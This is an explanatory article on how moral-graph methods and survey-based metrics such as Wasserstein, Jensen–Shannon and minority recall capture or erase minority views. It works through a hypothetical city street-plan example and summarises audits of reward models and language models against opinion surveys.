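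In the imaginary city, a resident who wants to keep current access for cars (answer C) might end up with a card about noticing who can't get where they need to go without a car. The card would record the resident's reason much better than a reward model could. But a model that followed the card might well recommend expansion with exemptions (answer B), and nothing on the card would show that its author opposes B.

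### Merging cards

Before the chatbot shows a participant their new card, the system looks for existing cards with similar lists of things to attend to, ignoring the titles. A language model then decides whether two cards match. They match only if people following either card would attend to exactly the same things, and each card's author would feel that the other card fully captures what they care about. If there is a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. In the trial, 500 participants ended up with 85 distinct cards.

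Even if the system applies this standard perfectly, it can merge people who disagree. Some of the 20 residents who favour B may also pay attention to who can't travel without a car. If their lists match those of C's supporters, they all share one card, although one group wants more car-free streets and the other wants none. The graph records which users belong to each card, so an auditor could count those users, but the count would mix support for two policies.

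Merging can also fail to combine the values of people who support the same option. Among C's supporters, the resident with limited mobility and the one who runs a delivery business would probably produce separate cards, and each card would then have to receive its own arrows.

### Stories and arrows

A language model selects cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. For each group of cards, it identifies what they are all about, what moving from one card to another would clarify, and how each item on the first card's list would change. It then turns this into a story. Each participant reads three stories and answers yes, no or not sure when asked whether the character became wiser.

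If the language model never pairs a card with a rival, the card gets no story and so can't be linked by an arrow. A value that is hard to relate to the others may therefore stay in the graph unconnected.

The stories are also meant to be persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues instruct the language model to write a change that looks like a plausible gain in wisdom, because they want to test that idea and not just ask which card people like. They acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result, and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that when people disagree strongly about a moral dilemma, language models draw on a narrower range of values than people do. That study examined moral advice, not stories about wisdom, but a model with this bias might write better stories when they end at a common value than when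 they end at a rare one. One could check this by writing equally good stories in both directions for every pair and seeing how many people approve of both.

Participants see the stories closest in theme to their own card, so people with related concerns, rather than a random sample of participants, decide most of the arrows around it. This may help a minority. If stories about card C mostly go to residents who also worry about getting around, C needs a majority among those residents rather than across the whole city.

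Few people vote on each arrow. If all 500 participants judged three stories each, they made 1,500 judgments. The final graph had 100 arrows, so each arrow received at most 15 judgments on average. If 40% of people would call a certain change wiser, a random group of 15 would still produce a majority for it about 21% of the time. With so few voters, whether the graph keeps a value, common or rare, depends a good deal on chance.

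### PageRank on the hundred residents

PageRank gives a card a high score if other cards point to it, especially if those cards have high scores themselves. One way to picture it is as a person wandering through the graph. At each step, with probability $d$, the wanderer follows an arrow from the current card to one that participants judged wiser. Otherwise the wanderer jumps to a card at random. From a card with no outgoing arrow, the next step is always a random jump. A card's score $s(v)$ is the share of time the wanderer spends there:

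$$s(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\left(\sum_{u \to v}\frac{s(u)}{k(u)} + \frac{D}{N}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of cards, $k(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving card $u$, and $D$ is the combined score of all cards with no outgoing arrows. The damping factor, $d$, is usually set to 0.85.

Suppose the city's interviews produce three cards, each named after the answer its authors favour, and all hundred residents judge each story. Most judge A wiser than B, and most judge C wiser than A. Every card receives the same amount $x$ from random jumps. B receives nothing else. A also receives 0.85 of B's score, for a total of $1.85x$. C also receives 0.85 of A's score, so it comes first with about $2.57x$. The scores must add up to 1, so $x$ is about 0.18.

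| What the residents judge | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is wiser than B, and C is wiser than A | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| A is wiser than both B and C | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| A is wiser than B, with no agreement between A and C | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The ten supporters of C are the same people in every row. The reward model fitted to their choices gave C about 5%, regardless of what others might have thought of their reasons. In the moral graph, C either wins the whole context or gets nothing from it. For C to win, at least 51 residents must agree that moving from A to C is a gain in wisdom, including at least 41 who don't favour C. If they do agree, it makes no difference whether ten residents or only one held the value at the start.

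The scores barely reflect how much support a card has. In the second row, B and C have the same score, although twice as many residents put B first. An arrow that 51 residents approved counts as much as one that 99 approved. A developer therefore can't tell from the moral graph alone that one resident in ten holds a view, and has to go back to the interviews and votes to find out.

C's win in the first row also depends on residents who may never have considered it. Everyone who judged A wiser than B adds to A's score, and most of A's score passes on to C. The Meaning Alignment Institute argues that if Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, then Alice has in effect endorsed Betty's judgment, so her vote can count for Carla. That is reasonable for expertise, but less convincing when Alice would reject Carla's value on sight. The 2023 design included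 a setting for how far to follow such chains. If only direct support counted, A would probably win instead of C, because 70 residents wrote A and ten wrote C.

In the first row, nobody has compared B with C. If a majority judged B wiser than C, the arrows would form a loop and each of the three cards would score one third.

### A context of its own

The calculation puts every card in one context, which disadvantages C. In a moral graph, each arrow belongs to a context, such as "when advising someone in distress", and each context has its own winner. A might win when the model discusses how a neighbourhood should use its streets, and C might win when it advises someone who can't walk far. Many residents who favour A would probably accept that. The context can change during a conversation, so the model could draw on both cards in a single exchange.

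This seems to be the best protection the method offers a minority value. It protects people with unusual circumstances, which an average can't do. It is less help to a dissenter who rejects the majority's answer in the majority's own context, such as a resident who thinks the whole plan is a mistake. It also gives power to whoever defines the contexts. A language model writes them, and participants see them only when they vote on an arrow. If the model never writes one about people who can't walk far, C has to compete with A in every context.

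### Conflicts that remain

Klingefjord and colleagues expect few real conflicts to reach this stage. Some apparent conflicts turn out to be only between slogans, and others disappear once each value is tied to its own context. In many of the remaining cases, participants find a third value that balances the two. When none of this works, the system leaves out the arrow between the two values, which happened for about 4% of comparisons. Klingefjord and colleagues call a graph with such gaps pluralistic because it leaves the model to use its discretion.

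The amount of disagreement needed to remove an arrow depends on the version of the rule. The paper's version requires a majority to support the arrow. The Institute's earlier report describes a stricter rule, which drops an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way or if the answers are too scattered. That rule removed two of 71 candidate arrows. Suppose 60 residents judge A wiser than C, 30 judge the reverse and 10 aren't sure. The majority rule would create the arrow, but the stricter rule probably wouldn't.

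The stricter rule gives dissenters something like a veto over an arrow, but the veto may not help them. In the last row of the table, there is no arrow between A and C, yet A still scores 0.48 against C's 0.26 because B's arrow still points to A. A system that retrieves only the winner will therefore always follow A, and the model can choose between the two values only if they tie. The stricter rule can also hurt a minority, because an arrow towards C now needs a majority with little opposition.

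Meaning Labs' *Our Tech* describes the moral graph as capturing a community's values "including disagreements and trade offs". The different cards preserve some of the disagreement, but the system removes disputes about which of two cards is wiser. A missing arrow between two cards could mean that people disagreed about which was wiser or that nobody was asked.

Klingefjord and colleagues found one small loop in their graph and ignored its arrows. They interpret loops as a sign that a question is about power, with winners and losers, and suggest handling such questions by ordinary voting or by training separate models. The 2023 design document expresses the hope that loops would reveal misuse, including "the numerous against minorities", because members of each group would claim that their own value was wiser and the arrows would point in conflicting directions.

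Loops could have served as a warning in the original design, where each person's vote was an arrow. Ten residents who disagreed with the other 90 would have created visible loops. Under the majority rule, if more than half of the residents share one ordering of the cards, every majority arrow follows that ordering and no loop can form. The warning therefore fails when a large group consistently overrides a small one, which is the case it was meant to catch.

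The scarcity of loops in the trial is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because a graph this sparse has few places where a loop could appear. The graph had 100 arrows, while its 85 cards make 3,570 possible pairs, though most of those pairs concern unrelated matters.

### From the graph to a trained model

Klingefjord and colleagues leave training to future work but describe two ways of doing it. In one, the system identifies the context of a conversation and retrieves the top card for it. People or a language model then rate possible replies by how well they follow that card. If card A wins the context, card C has no effect on training. C stays in the record, where anyone can find it, but a reply that follows C is rated well only if it also happens to follow A.

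The other way is to have a language model write a reply for every card and train a reward model to rank the replies in the order of their cards. C now affects training, but as an example of a worse answer. This also brings back the reward model's problems. Every comparison between A and C favours A, so the scores have no 90–10 split to reflect, and fitting will push them as far apart as the training allows. A developer who wanted to keep C in the output would have to use the graph differently, perhaps by retrieving several cards and asking for a reply that considers them all.

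In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord plans to fine-tune an open model with synthetic data as the next step. The effect of a minority value on the model's behaviour will remain theoretical until someone compares models trained this way with and without C's card.

### How much disagreement is a misunderstanding?

The case for the moral graph depends heavily on the claim that many value conflicts are illusions. The Institute's report on the first trial illustrates this with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. The survey doesn't ask what they think science or faith protects. If it did, the Institute expects that people who gave opposite answers would often recognise each other's reasons. In the abortion case, one person might advise talking to a religious leader because they think a young woman should have wise mentors,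 while another might say "her body, her choice" because they think people have to live with their decisions. Someone could accept both reasons.

That is plausible, and public arguments about slogans probably hide a lot of agreement. Moral judgments still vary a great deal, though. *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data* reports a US study in which participants rated how immoral various scenarios were on a scale from 0 to 5. A substantial share of them routinely gave opposite extremes, and 26% of all ratings were either 0 or 5. This doesn't refute the Institute's claim, because two people can attend to the same considerations and reach opposite verdicts. But if that is common, agreement about considerations resolves less moral disagreement than it seems to.

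A model usually has to give some kind of verdict. Residents might all agree that the city should notice who can't travel without a car, but still disagree about whether to close the street. The card contains no weights, so a model that turns it into advice has to weigh the considerations itself. A reader replying to *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a forum post that introduced the method, pointed out that the choice of format determines where readable human deliberation stops and the model's unreadable common sense takes over. At that point, the model settles the disagreement that the interview set aside, without a vote. The same reader hoped that later projects would address moral conflict directly.

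### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors include all three people who wrote the original moral graph paper, develops the moral graph into a broader programme for aligning AI systems together with the companies, markets and governments around them. The paper criticises two common ways of representing values. Preferences mix values with impulse, habit and social pressure, and they make a dispute about free speech look like a difference in taste. Plain text, such as a list of principles, can contain anything and leaves the model to infer how the principles fit together.

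The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* calls its alternative "thick models of value". A thick model restricts what counts as a value or a norm but leaves people free to hold different ones. It can require that a value have the right form, come from a real social practice, remain useful across different perspectives, or improve on an earlier value in a way people can explain. The moral graph, the paper's main example, applies the first and last of these requirements, using cards to set the form of a value and arrows to show which values improve on others. The paper compares such restrictions to grammar, which governs how people build sentences but not what they talk about.

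The abortion interview shows the limits of that comparison. "Abortion is murder" is a claim about what is true and what people may do. A format that accepts only things to pay attention to cannot record that claim, so here a rule about form also excludes content. Edelman and colleagues partly recognise this problem when they write that a slogan such as "Abolish the Police" may signal loyalty to a group, but may also be shorthand for a complex position on community safety and public spending. Looking for the value behind the slogan loses little if it only signals loyalty, but if it stands for a considered position, the interview should record that position as well.

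They make a related objection to cleaning up preferences by removing mistakes and addictions, because somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, and the preferences themselves can't settle that. The interview also depends on such a judgment, since a chatbot decides which of a person's criteria are merely instrumental. Edelman and colleagues accept that any thick model takes such a stance, and argue that it is better to take one openly.

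The most important change for dissenters is the attention to norms, the shared rules that people expect one another to follow. Edelman and colleagues draw on contractualism, a family of moral theories that ask whether people can justify a rule to everyone it affects. One version asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the rule. Edelman and colleagues apply this idea to a content moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. Most users might approve of a strict ban, but it would be hard to justify to the people it punishes.

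A small group fares quite differently under that test than under a majority arrow. For the street plan, the city would have to give the resident who can't walk far a reason to accept the closure, whether or not 51 residents found C's value wiser. An exemption might be enough. Someone would still have to decide which objections are reasonable, and a single stubborn resident could block a good plan if the standard were too generous. Edelman and colleagues have not built such a system, and they describe thick models as mostly theoretical. They also leave open whether the moral graph can work for larger and more diverse populations, and what formal guarantees a democratic method of combining values could offer.

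## Scoring a model by its match to survey opinion

The most common way to check whether a view has disappeared is to give a language model the multiple-choice questions from a public opinion survey and compare its answers with people's. This comparison uses two opinion distributions, one showing the share of people who chose each answer and the other showing the probability the model assigns to it. A distance formula turns the gap between them into one number, and the choice of formula strongly affects whether that number reflects the loss of a minority view.

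### The opinion-match score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set the usual pattern with 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, a collection they named OpinionQA. They use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work here means the share moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the answer scale. For answers numbered 1 to $N$, with model shares $p$ and human shares $h$, it equals

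$$W(p,h) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i-h_i)\right|$$

The largest possible distance is $N-1$, when everyone is at one end of the scale and the model is at the other. Dividing by that maximum, subtracting from 1 and averaging over a set of questions $Q$ gives the opinion-match score, which Santurkar and colleagues call alignment:

$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(p_q,h_q)}{N_q-1}\right)$$

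In the city, 70 residents favour broad expansion (A), 20 favour exemptions (B) and 10 favour current access (C). Suppose a model always answers A. Turning the residents' answers into the model's means moving B's 20% by one step and C's 10% by two, which is 0.4 units of work. Dividing by two, the number of steps from A to C, gives 0.2, so the model scores 0.80. Even the worst possible model, which always answers C, would score 0.20, so 0.80 is less impressive than it sounds.

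Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because survey answers often have an order. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is closer than one that says "not at all", but a formula that ignores order gives both models the same score. Czolgowski and Iyasele prefer this distance to the alternatives for the same reason in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

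Non-answers need separate rules. Santurkar and colleagues drop the "refused" option before computing the score and compare refusal rates separately. A model that refused nine times in ten could still get a perfect score based on the remaining tenth. If the last option is a hedge such as "neither", they place it at the average position of the other answers. On the city's ballot that is position 2, the same as B, so a model could represent all 20 supporters of B as having no preference without lowering its score.

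### Two distances that ignore order

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to 2,556 questions from two international surveys. Their score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, again averaged over questions. This formula compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+h)$:

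$$d_{\text{JS}}(p,h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\,\|\,m)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) compares models with 100 human labels per example. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance because it is symmetric and stays between 0 and 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is asymmetric and becomes infinite when the model gives no probability to an answer that someone chose.

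Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, use total variation, the share of probability that is in the wrong place:

$$\text{TV}(p,h)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i|p_i-h_i|$$

### Five outputs against the same residents

The table gives scores for five possible city models, including the reward model fitted earlier and the language model trained against it with a penalty weight of 0.2. Higher is better in the first two score columns, and lower is better in the last.

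| Output | A, B, C | Opinion-match score | 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Drops C only | 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Keeps all three in the wrong shares | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Fitted reward model | 64%, 32%, 5% | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Trained model | 97%, 3%, about 0% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

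The output that erases C gets a better opinion-match score than the one that keeps all three views. It also scores slightly better than the reward model, which still gives C about 5%. By definition, the score gives only a small penalty for moving C's 10% one step to B, even though the model then counts C's supporters as supporters of exemptions.

Total variation gives the same ranking, but Jensen–Shannon reverses it. An answer the model never gives adds half its human share to the squared distance. For the output that drops C, this is 0.05 of a total of 0.057, so the missing view accounts for nearly all of it. The penalty for a missing view shrinks as the view gets rarer. If 1% of residents favoured C and 20% favoured B, a model that moved C's 1% to B would still score 0.93.

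The score also depends on the logarithm base and on whether researchers take the square root. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the model that always answers A scores 0.66 rather than 0.59. Without the square root, the output that drops C scores 0.94 rather than 0.76. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to report both choices.

Another option is a chi-square measure, which gives errors on rare answers more weight by dividing each squared error by the human share. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) used both chi-square and Jensen–Shannon to compare models with security experts, and the models looked consistently closer to the experts under Jensen–Shannon. But even under chi-square, the output that drops C has a lower error (0.15) than the one that keeps all three views in the wrong shares (0.21).

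The comparison between those two outputs also depends on the order of the answers. A, B and C run naturally from most change to least. If the questionnaire had listed them as C, A, B, and a researcher had treated that order as a scale, both outputs would have scored 0.90. This matters in practice because only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets have a clear order, according to *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026). Total variation or Jensen–Shannon is safer for the rest.

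### High scores that show little knowledge

A model can also score well because of the population it is compared with. One that gave A, B and C equally often would score 0.70 against the city and 0.95 against a neighbouring city split 40–30–30, even though its answers used no information about either place. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found this pattern in real models. After the researchers corrected for the models' bias towards answers in certain positions, the models spread their answers fairly evenly whatever the question was, so they best matched the subgroups whose opinions were evenly divided.

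In *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), Mongolia ranked second among 66 countries and regions in how closely its survey answers matched those of a model that had seen almost no Mongolian text. Because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options, the score alone can't establish real similarity, though it doesn't rule it out.

A baseline helps in interpreting how well a model matches a country's opinion. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared a model's score for each country with the score that the average human distribution would get. One model looked close to Mongolian opinion, but the human average was closer.

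Averaging over questions also hides failures, because a large error on one question may barely change an average over hundreds. Durmus and colleagues found that their model gave a 1.35% probability to preferring a strong economy over a good democracy, although 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

### Errors that cancel

Errors can also cancel between groups, and no distance computed on the total will detect them. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size answering a question with two options. In one group 80% choose the first option, and in the other 20% do. A model asked to answer as each group swaps these percentages. Overall, the people and the model both split evenly between the options, so the total variation is zero and the opinion-match score would be a perfect 1.00. Within each group, the total variation is 0.6 and the score would be 0.40.

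That case is constructed, but *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a milder version from a real survey simulator. The simulator scored 0.85 for the whole sample and 0.40 among conservatives on a measure of how well it reproduced the relationships between people's characteristics and their answers. Because the samples were small, the paper calls the difference only suggestive.

The obvious remedy is to score each group separately and report the worst result. In the constructed case, a model that answers 50–50 for everybody is 0.3 away from each group, so a worst-group score ranks it above the model that reversed the groups. No model that gives both groups the same distribution can do better than 0.3 for the worse-off group. A perfect score for both therefore requires a model that has information about which group it is answering for.

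Developers who use worst-group scores need to recheck every group after each change. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned a model on its five worst-scoring demographic profiles out of 63, all of them American. All five improved, but the worst-scoring profiles were then those of elderly Chinese people.

Pooling answers from all groups favours the large ones, while averaging the groups' scores gives a group of 20 the same weight as a group of 2,000. Wu and Bodhwani advise choosing the method that fits the claim. Neither method will protect C if its ten supporters are scattered across every age, sex and party.

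### Counting the rare answers

A direct check on C has to look at the answer itself. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring how many low-frequency positions a system still contains, and one way to define this minority recall is

$$\text{minority recall} = \frac{\text{minority positions with a model share of at least } t}{\text{all minority positions}}$$

B and C are both minority positions in the city. With a threshold $t$ of 1%, recall is 0 for the model that always answers A, one half for the output that drops C, and 1 for both the output with the wrong shares and the fitted reward model. The trained model's recall is one half, because it gives B a 3% share and C almost none. At a threshold of 5%, the reward model's recall falls to one half, since C's unrounded share is 4.7%. If any probability above zero counts, the trained model's recall rises to 1, even though it gives C only about two times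 in a million. Researchers should therefore choose the threshold before seeing the results, preferably based on the number of answers a user might realistically see.

Recall also ignores proportions, so a model gets a perfect score if it gives every answer with equal frequency. Recall should be paired with a measure of error on rare answers, such as the model's share for C divided by the human share. This ratio is 0 for the output that drops C, 0.47 for the reward model, and 2 for the output with the wrong shares, which keeps C but doubles its share.

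### Whether differences between groups survive

A model can be fairly close to every group and still make the groups too alike. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure this for countries. For each survey item they average the countries' distributions with equal weight, compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the squared distance) between each country and that average, and take the mean over countries and items. They do this for the real and the simulated answers and report

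$$\text{CDP} = \frac{\text{mean divergence among simulated countries}}{\text{mean divergence among real countries}}$$

A value below 100% means that the model flattens differences, and a value above 100% means that it exaggerates them into caricature.

To test the measure, Chae and colleagues altered real survey data by known amounts. Moving every country 20% of the way towards the average reduced the divergence in the World Values Survey to 62% of its original value. This change added only 0.5% as much Jensen–Shannon error as a typical language model simulation, so it would barely have affected an ordinary accuracy score. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the gaps between countries, so shrinking the gaps by a fifth lowers the measure by more than a third.

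They then compared three ways of prompting four models to imitate people from different countries. One method had the lowest Jensen–Shannon error in six of eight comparisons, but it also flattened differences between countries the most in all eight, preserving between 14% and 59% of the divergence. The method's design may explain part of this, since it drew its imaginary people's traits from the same list for every country. Still, a developer who chose the method with the lowest error would usually have chosen the one that made countries look most alike.

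The measure does not capture the direction of differences between groups. The model that swapped the two groups in Wu and Bodhwani's example would score exactly 100%, because the groups are as far apart as they should be. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that two countries could swap positions without changing the result, and they recommend using the measure only alongside others.

### Small groups and sampling error

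Human shares are also estimates. If the hundred residents were a random sample from a larger city, the 95% confidence interval for C's share would run from about 5% to 17%. In a subgroup of 20 people, two of whom favour C, the interval would run from about 3% to 30%. A model can be shown to under-represent C in that subgroup only if it almost never gives that answer.

A model's score can usefully be compared with how much two samples of people differ from each other. Two random samples of 20 from the same city would have an average total variation of roughly 0.15, which is more than the 0.10 for the output that drops C altogether. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) made this comparison in a housing experiment with 18 small distributions. Matched samples of people differed from each other by 0.098 on average, while the best-known comparison in the study, between people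 and the model Qwen, came to 0.561, which is too large to be sampling noise.

*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) instead checked whether a subgroup's size correlated with the lead of its most popular answer over the runner-up. It found almost no correlation across 22,837 pairs of questions and subgroups, and concluded that small samples did not create the differences it saw between subgroups. This is somewhat reassuring, but for a given lead, a few extra respondents can still change the top answer more easily in a small group than in a large one. The top answer also doesn't show who disagreed with it.

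### Where the model's distribution comes from

All these measures need a distribution over the answer choices for the model. Santurkar and colleagues get one by taking the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters as its next word and rescaling them to add up to 1. A researcher can also sample many answers and count them, or ask the model what percentage of people would choose each answer.

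Meister and colleagues compared these methods on questions where a model had to imitate a demographic group. For sampling, they had the model write a sequence of 30 answers. GPT-4's average total variation was 0.550 with token probabilities, 0.278 with sequences and 0.229 with stated percentages. Giving every answer the same share would have scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did much worse than an uninformed guess with token probabilities and clearly better with the other two methods. Some of the error for sequences is unavoidable, since even 30 random draws from the human distribution would differ from it by about 0.115.

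They call the difference between stating a distribution and producing samples from it the knowledge-to-simulation gap. It appeared even when they told a model how biased a coin was and asked it to simulate flipping it. The model's token probabilities were far from the bias it had been given, while the sequences of flips it wrote and the percentages it stated were much closer.

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues found that the opinion-match score was higher when models stated percentages for the answers (0.84 to 0.88, depending on the model) than when the score used their token probabilities (0.77 to 0.80). The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of questions, but those answers were about equally accurate overall. The stated percentages scored higher mostly because they were spread more evenly across the answers, even a little more evenly than human opinion, while the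 token probabilities were concentrated on one or two answers.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) shows how much the way a model is asked can matter for rare answers. The model named two different travel destinations when researchers asked it 300 times for a single destination, but 35 when they asked it once for a whole distribution.

Stated percentages are a good test of how accurately a model can report public opinion, but they are a poor measure of whether a view survives in what it tells people. A city model could score a perfect 1.00 by stating the shares as 70%, 20% and 10%, then recommend A in every conversation, which would score 0.80. The 0.80 is the relevant figure for residents who rely on the model. An audit of a chatbot should therefore sample answers under the same settings its users get.

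Even for measuring what a model knows about opinion, asking it to state percentages isn't always the most accurate method. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that stated percentages worked well across all its datasets. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that they beat repeated sampling for most general-purpose models, but that repeated sampling tended to do better for models trained specifically on human behaviour. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), token probabilities with a statistical correction gave the closest match in 10 of 24 settings.

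The prompt also affects how well a model matches human responses. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), models imitated shoppers in an experiment on instant noodles. They reproduced the broad effects of different promotions but missed the unusually large and small purchases, and asking them to reason explicitly made the distributions worse. Merzlyakova and colleagues asked models the same questions in multiple-choice, agreement-scale and open-ended formats, and changing the format reversed some rankings.

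### Scoring a moral graph

Unlike a reward model, which can be converted into answer shares, a moral graph has none, so an auditor has to decide what to count. In the earlier case, residents judged A wiser than B and C wiser than A. Suppose 60 approved the change from B to A and 55 approved the change from A to C.

| What the auditor counts | A | B | C | Opinion-match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
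| Cards | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.70 |
| People who wrote each card | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Votes for arrows pointing to each card | 52% | 0% | 48% | 0.72 |
| The card that PageRank selects | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.20 |

The same graph can thus get a perfect score or the lowest possible score, depending on what is counted. Counting cards shows whether someone's value is on record, but it gives a card with one author the same weight as a card with 70. Counting authors recovers the residents' shares, but only because each policy in this example has its own card. Counting votes gives B a share of zero, because no story ended with someone adopting it.

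The last row is the strangest because C has the worst score where it succeeds most. The opinion-match score counts any departure from the original shares as an error, but the moral graph is designed to depart from them. A low score therefore can't distinguish a graph that worked as intended from one that went wrong.

The choice of ranking method also changes results on real data. Klingefjord and colleagues tracked the card "Informed Autonomy", the value that participants who had considered an abortion wrote most often. As they added more people's judgments to the graph, the card rose to the top by PageRank but slipped slightly by direct votes. They present the rise as a sign that the graph finds expertise. An auditor who looked only at direct votes would have concluded that the card was falling in the ranking.

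To compare the graph fairly with a reward model, a researcher could train one language model on each, ask both models the city's question many times, and count how often each answers A, B and C. The distances, minority recall and group scores would then be comparable between the two methods. The researcher would still need the graph and the interviews behind it to explain a low share for C.

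## Survey audits of reward models and language models

An auditor can score a reward model directly, without first training a language model on it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) did this for seven open reward models. Each model was shown a survey question and the list of possible answers, and scored each answer separately. The paper then converted each score $r$ into a share proportional to $e^{r}$. The same conversion gave the city's reward model 64% for A (broad expansion), 32% for B (exemptions) and 5% for C (current access).

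Elle compared these shares with the answers that 60 US groups gave to 493 OpinionQA questions, and with PRISM, a collection of 27,172 conversations in which people from many countries gave feedback on chatbot replies.

### What the reward models matched

On PRISM, the overall match ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia models. Scores varied much more between reward models than between demographic groups.

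This range is hard to interpret because the conversion depends on how far apart a model's scores are. Halving all the scores in the city's reward model would keep A, B and C in the same order but raise C's share from 5% to 14%. A developer who also halved the penalty weight in training would get the same language model as before. A reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score can also match people fairly well, because an even spread of answers often does. So the 0.930 doesn't show that Pythia captured people's views better than Beaver.

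Elle focuses more on which groups each model matched best. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 means both models put the groups in the same order and 0 means no relationship. The models came closest to people in the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political ideologies ranked low.

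The agreement was strong for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), and much weaker for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). For US citizenship it was only 0.05, but that figure is misleading because there were just two groups to rank. Any two models therefore either agree or disagree completely, and the average is 0.05 when five of the seven models rank one group higher and two rank the other higher. On PRISM, the correlations for individual attributes ranged from 0.08 to 0.66, so the evidence for a shared ranking comes mainly from the American survey.

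The seven models are also not all independent evidence, since three came from one project, OpenAssistant. Elle's results also don't rule out another explanation for the shared ranking. If the models' scores are fairly flat, they will all best match the groups whose opinions are most evenly divided, as an earlier study found for language models. People with extreme ideologies, who tend to give similar answers to one another, would then rank low regardless of what the models had learned. One could test this by ranking the groups against a perfectly even distribution and seeing how much of the pattern remains.

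Elle also tried to correct the mismatch by telling the reward model whose opinion to represent. The prompts gave a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or an earlier survey question with the group's answer. Most models matched the groups better without these prompts. On a separate test of stereotypes, the prompts made two of five models more likely to prefer the stereotyped sentence and one less likely. A developer therefore couldn't rely on describing the ten supporters of C in the prompt to make one of these models score replies as those supporters would.

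Elle ran these models between March and November 2024. They were already old when the results came out, and Elle planned to repeat the work on newer ones. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, 2025) examined ten newer open reward models by having them score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as a reply to value-laden prompts. Models with similar training goals differed widely, and some had worrying biases about particular identity groups. This supports Elle's finding that the choice of reward model matters a lot, but it doesn't show whether newer models still rank groups in the same order.

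### From OpinionQA to current language models

Researchers have audited language models for longer than reward models. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 US groups on the 1,498 questions in OpinionQA. Each group's answers were closer to the general population's than any model's were. All nine models poorly matched the answers of people aged 65 and over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

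OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model trained on human feedback, gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. On most questions it put nearly all its probability on one answer, and on contentious topics its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates.

OpenAI's davinci, which had no such training, scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.773 with conservatives, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.683. The later model matched both groups less well, and people often describe this as a shift towards liberals only because its match with conservatives fell further. Its answers also almost entirely left out the opinion of liberals who disapproved of Biden.

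Later audits cover more of the world. Liu and colleagues used 144 questions from the World Values Survey to compare models with 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average match, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and was furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). DeepSeek-R1's developer is Chinese, but the model's match with China was 0.817 when the questions were in English, slightly below GPT-5's 0.835.

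Prompting worked much better here than it did for reward models. Asking DeepSeek-R1 the questions in Chinese raised its match with Chinese opinion to 0.850, and also telling it to answer as a Chinese person raised it to 0.883. Switching to the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons across eight languages. However, the models were stating percentages, so a better prompt may have improved the estimate of Chinese opinion without changing the advice a Chinese user would get.

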